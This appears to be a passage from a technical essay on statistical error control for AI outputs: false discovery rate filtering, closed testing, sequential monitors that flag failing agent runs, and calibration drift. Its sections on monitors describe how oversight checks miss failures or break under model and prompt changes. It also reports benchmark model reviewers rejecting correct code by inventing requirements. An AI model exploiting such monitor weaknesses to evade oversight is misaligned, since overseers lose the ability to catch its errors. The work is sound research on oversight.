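*Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2020) defines a filter as any rule for keeping part of a certified set. In its example, a researcher makes six discoveries in a tree of hypotheses, one of them false. Three of the six are end points, including the false one, so keeping only the end points doubles the false discovery proportion from 1/6 to 1/3. This filter tends to keep hypotheses deep in the tree, where more of the null hypotheses are true.

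Arguments have the same tendency if inherited errors count, because every step adds another chance of a mistake. Suppose each pump claim has a 2% chance of an original error, independently of the others, and the overseer certifies all ten. Counting inherited errors, an average of 5.6% of the ten claims and 7.7% of the three end points are wrong, and the recommendation has a 13.2% chance of being wrong.

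Filtering can also raise the FDP by merging true discoveries. In a simulated genetic study, Katsevich and colleagues placed variants in blocks of 30 neighbours that tend to occur together. A real effect then produces many discoveries in one block, and researchers report only the strongest. This can reduce dozens of true discoveries to one while leaving isolated false discoveries in place. In one run, the FDP of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure was 8% before filtering and 36% after. A reader who keeps only the conclusion drawn from six sound premises merges claims in a similar way.

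### Why a per-output guarantee survives selection

If a set of claims contains no wrong claim, neither does any part of it. A 5% limit on the per-output error rate therefore still holds for someone who reads only the end points, only the recommendation or only the claims they like best, even if they didn't choose what to read in advance.

An FDR limit that holds for every possible selection must also limit the per-output error rate, a result that Xu and colleagues credit to Finner and Roters. A reader could happen to keep exactly the wrong claims every time. That reader's FDP would be 100% whenever the certified set contains an error and zero otherwise, so the FDR, which is the average FDP, would equal the per-output error rate.

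To cover inherited errors, the certified set should be ancestor-closed, meaning that it includes every earlier step on which any claim the reader picks depends. The guarantee still doesn't cover selection among outputs, such as when a manager opens only the reports that recommend a purchase.

### Choosing the filter in advance

An overseer who finds the per-output limit too strict can keep an FDR limit by deciding beforehand which part of the certified set to report. Katsevich and colleagues call their method for this Focused BH. With m claims and an FDR limit of q, it works as follows:

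1. Choose the filter before seeing the p-values.
2. For each candidate threshold t, select the claims with p-values at or below t and apply the filter to them.
3. Estimate the share of wrong claims among those left as m × t divided by the number left.
4. Find the largest t for which this estimate is at most q, and report the claims left at that threshold.

The numerator is the same as in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because a filter can't add wrong claims. Only the denominator changes, from the number of claims selected to the number the reader will see.

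The table applies an end-point filter to the pump claims, with the same p-values as before and q = 10%.

| Threshold | Claims selected | End points left | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.006 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3% |
| 0.011 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3.7% |
| 0.044 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 5 | 22% |
| 0.048 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 8 | 16% |
| 0.055 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | 1, 5, 9 | 18% |

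Higher thresholds all give estimates above 40%, so the overseer uses 0.011 and reports claims 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary procedure uses a threshold of 0.055, and someone who read only the end points would see claims 1, 5 and 9, with an estimated 18% wrong.

Between the third and fourth rows, the overseer selects one more claim but has one fewer end point. Claim 5 rests on both claim 2 and claim 3, so selecting it replaces two end points with one. This can't happen on a tree, where a claim has at most one premise and can replace at most one end point.

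Katsevich and colleagues show that Focused BH controls the FDR for positively dependent p-values if the filter is monotonic, meaning that selecting more claims or lowering their p-values never leaves fewer claims after filtering. The end-point filter is monotonic on trees but not on general graphs. On general graphs, their proof still applies if the p-value of each wrong claim is independent of all the others, which is doubtful for claims from the same output.

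The overseer can multiply the estimate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which works for any filter and any dependence. In the pump example, this leaves only claims 1 and 2. Katsevich and colleagues warn that this version might be very conservative, and suggest that controlling the familywise error rate may be simpler when dependence is a major concern. They also propose a softer end-point filter that is monotonic on general graphs. However, it gives a discovery less weight if it shares genes with smaller discoveries, and claims have no obvious counterpart to genes.

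A filter that keeps only claims whose premises have all passed is easier to justify. *Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing* (Bogomolov and Nandi, 2025) notes that it is monotonic on every directed acyclic graph. With this filter, Focused BH certifies the same six pump claims as DAGGER, but the FDR limit applies to the six as a group, not to whichever one the reader uses.

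The loss of power can be modest when there are many end points. Katsevich and colleagues tested one genetic variant for links with 3,265 diseases, arranged in a tree from general to specific. At a target of 5%, Focused BH yielded 24 end points, ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg followed by filtering yielded 28 but without a guarantee, and Holm's method, which controls the familywise error rate, yielded 13.

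For a single conclusion, Focused BH is needlessly strict. If the filter keeps only claim 7, at most one claim is left, so the recommendation needs a p-value of at most 0.1/10 = 0.01. That is the Bonferroni level for ten claims, although the reader will see only one. The method corrects for all ten because its estimate does not account for how many wrong claims the filter removes.

### Weighting errors by the path that led to them

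Another approach changes the error rate so that a wrong claim on a thin branch counts for more. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, group the hypotheses that share a parent into a family and test a family only after rejecting its parent. They then average the FDPs of the families at a given depth, weighting each one by

1/(n₁ × n₂ × … ),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of rejections in the families along the path that leads to it. The expected value of this average is their selective FDR for that depth.

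Suppose an overseer certifies one figure from each of two documents. The model draws one wrong claim from the first figure and nine correct claims from the second. If the overseer certifies all ten claims, the ordinary FDP among them is 10%. The selective version is 50%, because it gives each figure's family of claims a weight of 1/2, and the only claim in the first family is wrong.

Their procedure, TreeBH, applies Benjamini-Hochberg separately to each family. Each family is tested at level q multiplied by the proportion of hypotheses rejected in each family above it on the path. With q = 10%, an overseer who certifies two of four starting claims tests the families below those two at 5%. If one of five claims in one of these families passes, the family below that claim is tested at 1%.

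On a straight chain, every family has one member, so TreeBH tests every step at exactly 10%. This avoids the lenient levels that DAGGER uses for the final steps. TreeBH can also be run without knowing how many claims come later, so an overseer can put off checking a branch until its first claim has passed.

But it works only on trees, and the pump example isn't a tree because claims 4, 5 and 6 each have two premises. It also assumes strong heredity, so the p-values have to cover inherited errors. And if an argument has several branches, the selective FDR is an average over them, so a given conclusion can be wrong more often than the average.

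### Bounds for any set chosen afterwards

Often nobody knows in advance which claims a reader will want. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, therefore let the user pick any set of hypotheses, even after seeing the results. Their procedure then gives an upper bound on the number of errors in that set. With probability at least 1 − α, the bounds for all possible sets hold at once.

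They get these bounds from closed testing, an older method that tests groups of hypotheses. For claims, it has three steps:

1. For every group of claims, test at level α the hypothesis that all claims in the group are wrong.
2. Reject a group's hypothesis only if the test rejects it and also rejects the hypothesis for every larger group that contains it.
3. For the reader's chosen set, find the largest group inside it whose hypothesis was not rejected. The size of that group is the bound on the number of wrong claims.

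To see why this works, let W be the group of all wrong claims. The hypothesis for W is true, so the test in step 1 rejects it with probability at most α. When the test does not reject it, step 2 can't reject the hypothesis for any group inside W. One such group is the wrong claims in the reader's set, so the bound is at least the number of those claims. The same argument covers every set the reader could pick, so the guarantee still holds when the reader chooses late.

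Ten claims form 1,023 groups, and the number doubles with each extra claim. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, give an exact shortcut for the Simes test, which rejects the hypothesis for a group of k claims if, for some i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/k. Let h be the size of the largest group that closed testing does not reject. The number of claims in a set S that are guaranteed sound is then the largest value, over u from 1 to the size of S, of

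1 − u + (number of claims in S with p-values at or below uα/h).

For the pump claims at α = 10%, h is 7. Claims 1, 2 and 3 have p-values below 0.1/7 = 0.014, so u = 1 gives three sound claims. The table shows the bounds for several sets. The bounds all hold simultaneously with 90% confidence if the p-values are independent or suitably positively dependent.

| Set the reader chooses | Claims | Most that can be wrong |
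|---|---|---|
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The six that Benjamini-Hochberg certifies | 6 | 3 |
| All ten | 10 | 7 |
| Support set of the recommendation | 7 | 4 |
| End points 7, 9 and 10 | 3 | 3 |
| The recommendation | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows provide no guarantee. If the other nine p-values stayed the same, the recommendation would need a p-value of about 0.017 or less to have its own guarantee.

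Closed testing can also show that a set contains sound claims without identifying them. Suppose three of four claims have p-values of 0.06 and the fourth has 0.5. At α = 10%, the method certifies none of them individually, but it guarantees that at least two of the first three are sound. This is useful to a researcher choosing leads to follow up, but not to someone whose conclusion depends on all three being sound.

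Goeman and colleagues found that the bounds are relatively powerful for large sets and may be weak for single hypotheses. A recent application to model-written text shows the same pattern. In *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a lower bound on the share of tokens (words or word fragments) that carry a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that the model adds as it writes. For a passage of 251 tokens, the bound was only 4.8%. For three passages totalling 1,868 tokens, it was 36.1%, although the true share was 97.5%. Adding up separate bounds for the three passages gave 14.6%. A single conclusion is the smallest possible selection, so an overseer should expect closed testing to be weakest there.

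A weaker version of the guarantee limits the average FDP instead of giving a bound that holds with high probability. Xu and colleagues show that several FDR methods can let the user choose from a list of sets after seeing the results, while keeping the expected FDP of the worst set on the list within α. The list doesn't usually include every subset, and Benjamini-Hochberg gains little from this approach. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) describes a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that can certify more claims than the original, but the user can't go back to the original procedure's set after seeing the results.

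### Bounds at every threshold

An overseer might choose only the threshold after seeing the results, starting with a strict one and loosening it until enough claims pass. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, May 2026) gives a bound on the FDP that holds at every threshold simultaneously. The bound uses conformal p-values, which compare each new case with a calibration set, as in the earlier example of claim 4.

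These p-values depend on each other because they share a calibration set. But if the wrong claims (the true nulls) are exchangeable with the calibration cases, only the order of the scores matters, and a computer can simulate the joint distribution exactly. Song and colleagues use these simulations to compute a curve G(t). With the chosen probability, at most m × G(t) wrong claims have p-values at or below t, for every t at once, where m is the total number of claims. Dividing m × G(t) by the number of claims that pass gives the bound on the FDP. For example, if G(0.01) is 2% for 1,000 claims, the bound is 20 wrong claims at that threshold, so if 200 claims pass, the bound on the FDP is 10%.

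Two facts tighten the bound. Loosening the threshold can't add more wrong claims than it adds claims, and the number of large p-values limits how many claims can be wrong. With a target of 90%, the bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs on synthetic data and 92 of 100 on data about which drugs bind to which disease targets.

Song and colleagues also ran Benjamini-Hochberg without such a bound, starting at a level of 5% and raising it by five percentage points at a time until at least 5% of the cases passed. The final level understated the true FDP, while their bound stayed above it.

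Exchangeability is harder to defend for the claims in a single output. Several wrong claims that come from one misread log will have similar scores, unlike wrong claims from unrelated outputs, so the simulated curve would be too low. Pooling claims from many outputs should reduce the problem. The bound also applies only to sets of claims defined by a threshold, not to individual claims. If ten claims pass with a bound of 10%, one may be wrong, and it may be the recommendation.

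### Testing the conclusion with its support set

The simplest fix is to test everything the reader will rely on as a single unit. If someone will act on the recommendation, the overseer should accept or reject claims 1 to 7 together, because certifying them one by one may leave an error among them. The intersection-union test does this by giving the support set the largest p-value among its claims. For the pump this is 0.65, so the overseer rejects the recommendation.

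Suppose claim 4 had a p-value of 0.03 instead. The largest p-value would then be the recommendation's own, 0.12, so the overseer would still not certify the recommendation at the 10% level, although DAGGER would.

Padding doesn't weaken this test, because remarks outside the support set have no effect and extra steps inside it only add claims that must pass. An overseer with a large batch of outputs can also enter one such p-value per conclusion into the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The FDR is then the expected share of accepted conclusions that have flawed support sets, so the limit applies to the same conclusions the reader acts on. The procedure's conditions on dependence then apply to conclusions from different outputs, where they are usually more plausible than for claims within one output.

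The overseer gives up partial results in exchange. One doubtful premise is enough to reject the recommendation, and an engineer who could have used the certified figures for flow, power and running hours gets nothing. Long arguments often fail the check even when they are sound. The by-products have no guarantee, and a missing arrow in the graph can leave a necessary premise untested.

The overseer must also decide in advance which conclusion matters. If the reader may act on any of the three end points and each support set is tested at level α, the chance of accepting at least one end point with a flawed support set can reach 3α. Testing each support set at α/3 limits that chance to α.

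An engineer who also wants the other figures can get them from a separate filter that limits the per-output error rate. If the overseer allows a 5% error rate for the recommendation and 5% for the filter, at most 10% of outputs contain either an accepted recommendation with a flawed support set or a wrong claim that the filter kept.

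## Monitoring during a run and across many runs

The methods so far check an output after the model has finished it, except for the one that stops a model at a calibrated threshold. Checking at the end can be too late for an AI agent that sends emails, changes files or runs machinery as it works. An overseer can instead monitor the agent during the run and raise an alarm when the run looks likely to fail.

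A monitor flags runs instead of certifying claims, so its null hypothesis is that the run is sound. It usually controls the false alarm rate, which here is the probability of flagging a sound run at any point before it ends.

### Testing after every step

Suppose a monitor tests each step of a 20-step run at the 5% level. If the results are independent, a sound run has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of setting off at least one false alarm.

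After each step, the monitor could instead reassess all the evidence so far. Successive tests then share most of their data, so false alarms still build up, though more slowly. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates 200 tosses of a fair coin and tests for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At the 5% level, at least one of the five tests gives a false positive in 16.5% of simulations. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a 1974 result that the rate is nearly 20% with ten tests. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) point out that someone who keeps collecting data and testing will typically reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

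*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a language model used as a judge has changed how it scores. When the judge had not changed, repeating a conventional 5% test after every new score gave a false alarm in 75% of score streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A sequential test designed to keep that rate below 10% gave a false alarm in about 3% of streams.

An overseer who knows the number of tests in advance can control the overall error rate by using a stricter significance level for each test. McPherson found that testing ten times at the 1.07% level keeps the overall rate at 5%. But an overseer rarely knows how many steps an agent will take.

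### The running likelihood ratio

A sequential test keeps a running measure of evidence that the overseer can inspect after every step. The standard choice is the likelihood ratio,

Mₜ = (probability of the first t observations in a failing run) / (their probability in a sound run).

Suppose a checker marks each step as fine or doubtful, independently of the other steps, and marks 10% of steps as doubtful in sound runs and 40% in failing runs. A doubtful mark multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a fine mark multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The ratio starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 5%.

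| Step | Mark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubtful | 4 |
| 2 | Fine | 2.7 |
| 3 | Doubtful | 10.7 |
| 4 | Doubtful | 42.7 (alarm) |

In a sound run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. The gambler starts with $1 and plans to stop on reaching $20. No stopping plan can raise the average outcome of a fair game above $1 if the gambler can't go into debt. If the gambler reaches $20 with probability p, the average outcome is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality from 1939:

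P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α.

The marks don't have to be independent, as long as the two probabilities account for the dependence. The run can also be any length. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) stresses that a user of such a test may stop at any time and for any reason.

The test is usually stricter than it needs to be. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains that Ville's inequality is exact only if the ratio never jumps past the threshold. In the example, the ratio jumps from 10.7 to 42.7, and a sound run of ten steps sets off a false alarm only 1.8% of the time.

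### Estimating the ratio for AI agents

Nobody knows the exact probabilities for a real agent. *E-valuator* estimates them from past runs. Its null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, meaning that the final answer will be correct, so a run that reaches the right answer through a bad argument counts as a success. The method has four steps:

1. After each action, a verifier model scores the run so far.
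2. Using half of the calibration runs, train a simple classifier for each step to estimate g, the probability of success given the scores so far.
3. Convert g into an estimated likelihood ratio, (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of runs that succeed.
4. On the other half, record the highest ratio that each successful run reached, and set the alarm threshold so that few successful runs exceed it.

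If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 6.

The last step replaces the threshold of 1/α because Ville's inequality doesn't cover an estimated ratio. The new threshold limits the false alarm rate to α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs. For α = δ = 5%, this requires at least 59 successful runs, and with fewer the monitor never raises an alarm.

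The researchers tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-using agents and the model Claude Sonnet 4. E-valuator kept false alarms within the limit on all six. The table shows results for four of the methods at a false-alarm limit of 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Method | False alarms | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
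| Flag if the verifier's score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, with a version of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, with a threshold set as in step 4 | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Few overseers would accept a 40% limit, but these verifiers were weak. On average, they ranked successful runs above failing ones only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The token savings from stopping flagged runs early also varied. On the MATH dataset, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the questions at random would have kept about 84% of its accuracy.

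An independent comparison was less favourable to the likelihood ratio. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found that a single threshold on the raw score was competitive with E-valuator on mathematics and on harmful conversations. With the plain 1/α threshold, E-valuator exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on mathematics for one of two models. The single threshold also raised alarms earlier, typically about halfway through a wrong solution. However, the paper measured delay only on the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches harder cases can look slower.

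The quality of the scores probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The likelihood ratio adds little when the verifier is already good. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a trained verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, the share of failures caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm limit near 30%. An overseer should therefore try a single calibrated threshold first and put any remaining effort into a better verifier.

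### Missed failures

Limiting false alarms does not limit missed failures. In the example with doubtful marks, the monitor flags 64% of failing runs within ten steps and misses the other 36%.

*E-valuator* notes that an overseer who cares more about missed failures can swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is then that the run will fail, and the overseer clears a run only with enough evidence that it will succeed. This limits the share of failing runs that the overseer clears. But because the test now gathers evidence of success, the overseer may not flag an uncleared run until it ends.

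The overseer can keep the early alarms by using a single threshold on the score. Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold using only failing calibration runs, so that at most a set share of them never trigger an alarm. They found this kept missed failures within the limit, but false alarms were frequent when the limit was low.

This calibration takes more labeling when agents rarely fail. A 5% limit on missed failures needs at least 19 failing runs, and if 1% of runs fail, the overseer has to label about 1,900 runs to find them. Planting errors reduces the labeling but can give a threshold that is too lenient if the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), language models reviewing code for hardware designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs.

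### When most alarms are false

Suppose an overseer monitors 10,000 runs, of which 1% are flawed. The monitor detects 80% of flawed runs and raises false alarms on 5% of sound ones. It raises 80 true alarms on the 100 flawed runs and 495 false ones on the 9,900 sound runs, so 86% of its alarms are false.

| Flawed runs | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
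|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 30% | 5% | 2,400 | 350 | 13% |

The monitor in the first row is still useful. It narrows 10,000 runs to 575, and only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged runs (0.2%) are flawed. It would be a poor basis for shutting agents down automatically, because six of every seven shutdowns would interrupt a sound run. To cut false alarms to 10% of flags without losing detections, the overseer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, which takes more than 1,100 sound runs to calibrate.

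Real reviewers can have much higher false alarm rates than 5%. Mahmud gave 12 model reviewers 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. One module in each pair worked and the other had a bug. Reviewers saw the specification and one module at a time. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Together, the 12 reviewers made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs.

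Half of the modules in this benchmark are buggy. The last column shows what the same error rates would lead to if only 1% were buggy.

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | False among rejections, half buggy | False among rejections, 1% buggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 12% | 93% |
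| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 23% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 37% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36% | 98% |

The figures for the best reviewers are uncertain. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two of the 114 correct modules, so its true rate of rejecting correct modules could plausibly be from 0.2% to 6%.

The reviewers often misapplied rules of the Verilog language or invented requirements that the specification did not contain. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejections. Asking three of the models five times each and taking the majority verdict did not help, because they gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of modules.

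This matters for an overseer who plans to send every alarm to a second check. If the second check confirms 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, the 575 alarms above shrink to 72 true and 25 false. These figures hold only if the second check doesn't repeat the monitor's mistakes, so it should come from a different model, a person or a program that tests the result.

A monitor can also raise a correct alarm for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but identified the defect in only 41%. An engineer who investigates the stated reason and finds nothing wrong might dismiss the alarm and miss the bug.

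### The error rate among accepted answers

In much work on language models, "FDR" means the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rather than the average share of wrong claims within an output. If 100 accepted answers each contain nine correct claims and one wrong one, the FDR within outputs is 10%, but if one wrong claim makes the whole answer wrong, the FDR among answers is 100%.

*COIN*, presented by Wang, Duan and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses the term in this second sense. The model gives one answer per question, and the user accepts it if its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the accepted calibration answers and how many of them are wrong, then computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It picks the most lenient threshold where the bound is within the limit both there and at every stricter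 threshold.

With an error limit of 10% at 95% confidence, at most four of 100 accepted calibration answers can be wrong. Four wrong answers give an upper bound of 8.9%, while five give 10.2%, which is over the limit. The user needs at least 29 accepted answers even if none are wrong. In tests on text and image questions, COIN stayed within its limits and kept more correct answers than an earlier method that applies Benjamini-Hochberg to whole answers.

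This limit is close to a limit on the conclusion-level error rate, but it covers only wrong final answers, not flaws in the reasoning. It may also stop holding if the questions become harder.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to a language model that judges other models' answers. If the judge is confident, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again, abstaining if still uncertain. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. The table shows how many verdicts the system accepted when Qwen3-14B judged answers from Llama-3.1-70B.

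| Dataset | No search, 20% limit | With search, 20% limit | With search, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 84% | 100% | 46% |
| PopQA | 15% | 77% | 4% |
| HotpotQA | 24% | 53% | 7% |
| Natural Questions | 12% | 51% | 5% |

Searching therefore helps a lot when the limit is lenient, but at a limit of 10% the judge still abstains on nearly everything outside TriviaQA. The proof also covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the method searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter version that corrects for this search.

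An accepted verdict can pass a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and the error rate among verdicts that pass an answer may be much higher than the rate among all accepted verdicts. Suppose the system accepts 1,000 verdicts, of which 900 reject an answer, all rightly, and 100 pass one, 50 of them wrongly. The error rate is 5% among all accepted verdicts but 50% among those that pass an answer. An overseer who uses only the answers that pass should calibrate only on the verdicts that passed them.

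### Flagging claims and outputs together

An overseer may want to limit the share of false alarms both among flagged claims and among flagged outputs, but limiting one doesn't ensure a limit on the other. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 90 claims in nine flawed outputs and wrongly flags one claim in each of ten sound outputs. Only 10% of the flagged claims are false alarms, but 10 of the 19 flagged outputs (53%) are sound.

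Wang and Dai (2025), in *Online multi-layer FDR control*, handle several such levels at once, for hypotheses that arrive one at a time. They designed their methods for drug screening, but the definitions suit monitoring well. For an overseer, the null hypothesis for an output is that every claim in it so far is sound, and the overseer flags the output on flagging any of its claims. (The method suits certification less well, because it would count an output as a false discovery only if all its claims were wrong.)

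Their simplest method gives the i-th claim a separate level for each layer,

βᵢ × (R + 1),

where R is the number of claims or outputs that the overseer has already flagged in that layer, and the βᵢ are fixed numbers that add up to α. The overseer flags a claim only if its p-value is below the claim level and, unless its output already has a flag, below the output level as well.

In each layer, a sound claim causes a new false alarm with probability at most βᵢ(R + 1), and this false alarm makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the flags. The product of these two bounds is βᵢ, so the total over all claims is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts.

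The levels can become very strict. Suppose α = 10%, βᵢ = α/(i(i + 1)), and the overseer has flagged nine claims in four outputs before the 100th claim arrives. The claim level is then 0.01% and the output level is 0.005%. Producing a p-value as low as 0.005% takes about 20,000 labelled sound claims. Another version, based on LORD, restarts the sequence of βᵢ in a layer after each new flag in that layer, so its levels rise again. This version generally detected the most in Wang and Dai's simulations.

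The target FDR in those simulations was 10%, but an older single-layer method had a group-level FDR above 40% when signals were strong and each group's hypotheses arrived together. The multi-layer methods kept the FDR within the target at both levels, although adding layers reduces their power.

The proofs require each sound claim's p-value to remain valid given the earlier decisions. This is doubtful within one run, because a checker that misreads a log and wrongly flags one claim will probably flag the next claim based on that log too. The overseer can avoid part of the problem by computing a single p-value for each run and applying an ordinary online method to the sequence of runs. That limits the share of flagged runs that are false alarms, but it doesn't show which claim caused the alarm.

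## Checking that a guarantee holds in use

A guarantee can stop holding without any visible change in the checker. It may work poorly for some kinds of task, the model may change, or the labels used for calibration may be wrong. The overseer therefore has to check for each of these problems, and most fixes need new labels.

### Weak protection for some kinds of task

Because a marginal guarantee holds only on average, an overall error rate of 10% can hide a rate of 2% on the easy 80% of tasks and 42% on the hard 20%. To detect this difference, the overseer has to compute the rate separately for each kind of task. The overall rate also changes with the mix of tasks. If half of next year's tasks are hard, it rises to 22% even if the filter does no worse on either kind.

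An overseer can get a guarantee for each of several groups of outputs chosen in advance, but no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual output without assumptions about the data. The simplest way to get these group guarantees is to calibrate a separate threshold on each group's past outputs. The overseer must be able to identify a new output's group before knowing whether the output is right, and each group needs at least 19 calibration outputs for a 5% limit.

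In 2024, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès made the threshold depend on features of the prompt and response, so that similar groups could share data. Their method can also relax the error limit for outputs that would otherwise lose too many claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* introduces a later method, MACI, which keeps the limit fixed and gives each group its own threshold. MACI combines three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true. It sorts the claims from most to least likely and keeps adding claims until the product of their probabilities would fall below the threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims.

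The table compares the methods on medical questions, with a target of 80% of outputs free of false claims.

| Risk of false claims | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues, fixed limit | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Medium | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| High | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| Claims kept, all groups | 6% | 56% | 71% |

The single threshold meets the target overall but misses it by 7 points in the riskiest group. MACI stays within a point of the target in every group. MACI keeps more claims partly because its scores are better, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds. On biographies, the 2024 method with a relaxed limit kept 26% of claims and left 72% of outputs error-free, while MACI kept 28% and left 90% error-free.

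*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the mix of tasks changes. Three small models answered multiple-choice science questions and abstained when unsure, with a 10% limit on the error rate among their answers. The researchers calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it never exceeded the limit.

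They had defined difficulty by the same score the threshold used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score to define difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, depending on the model.

The full method arranges the groups in a tree, from all questions down to subjects and difficulty levels. It tries the most specific group's threshold first and falls back to broader groups. The Bonferroni correction makes the limits hold for all groups at once. In 500 trials where the mix of questions didn't change, Qwen3-4B never exceeded the overall limit, but the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 48%.

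Much of this protection came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to answer the same share of questions, it protected the worst group about as well. The tree is useful mainly for finding how strict to be. An overseer with only a few groups could instead tighten a single threshold until the worst group meets the limit on labelled data, then confirm the result on new data.

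The amount of labelling needed grows quickly with the number of groups. With five groups and a Bonferroni correction, a 10% limit requires at least 44 error-free accepted answers in each group, up from 29 for a single group. Salem and colleagues note that dividing 57 subjects into three difficulty levels each would create 171 groups at the finest level, most of them too small to calibrate.

### New tasks, new models and training against the checker

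Calibration assumes that new outputs resemble the calibration outputs. Even a new prompt can break this assumption. Salem and colleagues set a threshold using a standard prompt, then asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step. The error rate among its answers rose from 7% to 20%, twice the limit. Recalibrating on outputs from the new prompt brought the error rate back down to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

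The overseer could have noticed this change without any labels, because the share of questions answered under the old threshold fell from 87% to 67%. A sudden change in the share of outputs accepted or in the distribution of scores is a reason to stop and recalibrate. But a steady acceptance rate doesn't show that the guarantee still holds, since a new model could make different mistakes that get the same scores as before.

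A threshold from another set of tasks can also be too strict. When the researchers applied a threshold from a harder set of exam questions to the science questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29%, and the other two models answered none. Calibrating Llama on the science questions alone gave these results:

| Labelled science questions | Share answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 500 | 70% |

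When labels for the new tasks are scarce, the overseer can reweight the old ones. A simple classifier estimates how much more common each kind of question is now than in the calibration set, and the overseer gives the more common kinds more weight. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* tests this by calibrating on easier medical questions and moving to harder ones. The target was 80% error-free outputs, but without reweighting the share fell to 68%, 65% and 77% in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups. With reweighting, the shares were 76%, 84% and 75%, so the method helped in the first two groups but not the third.

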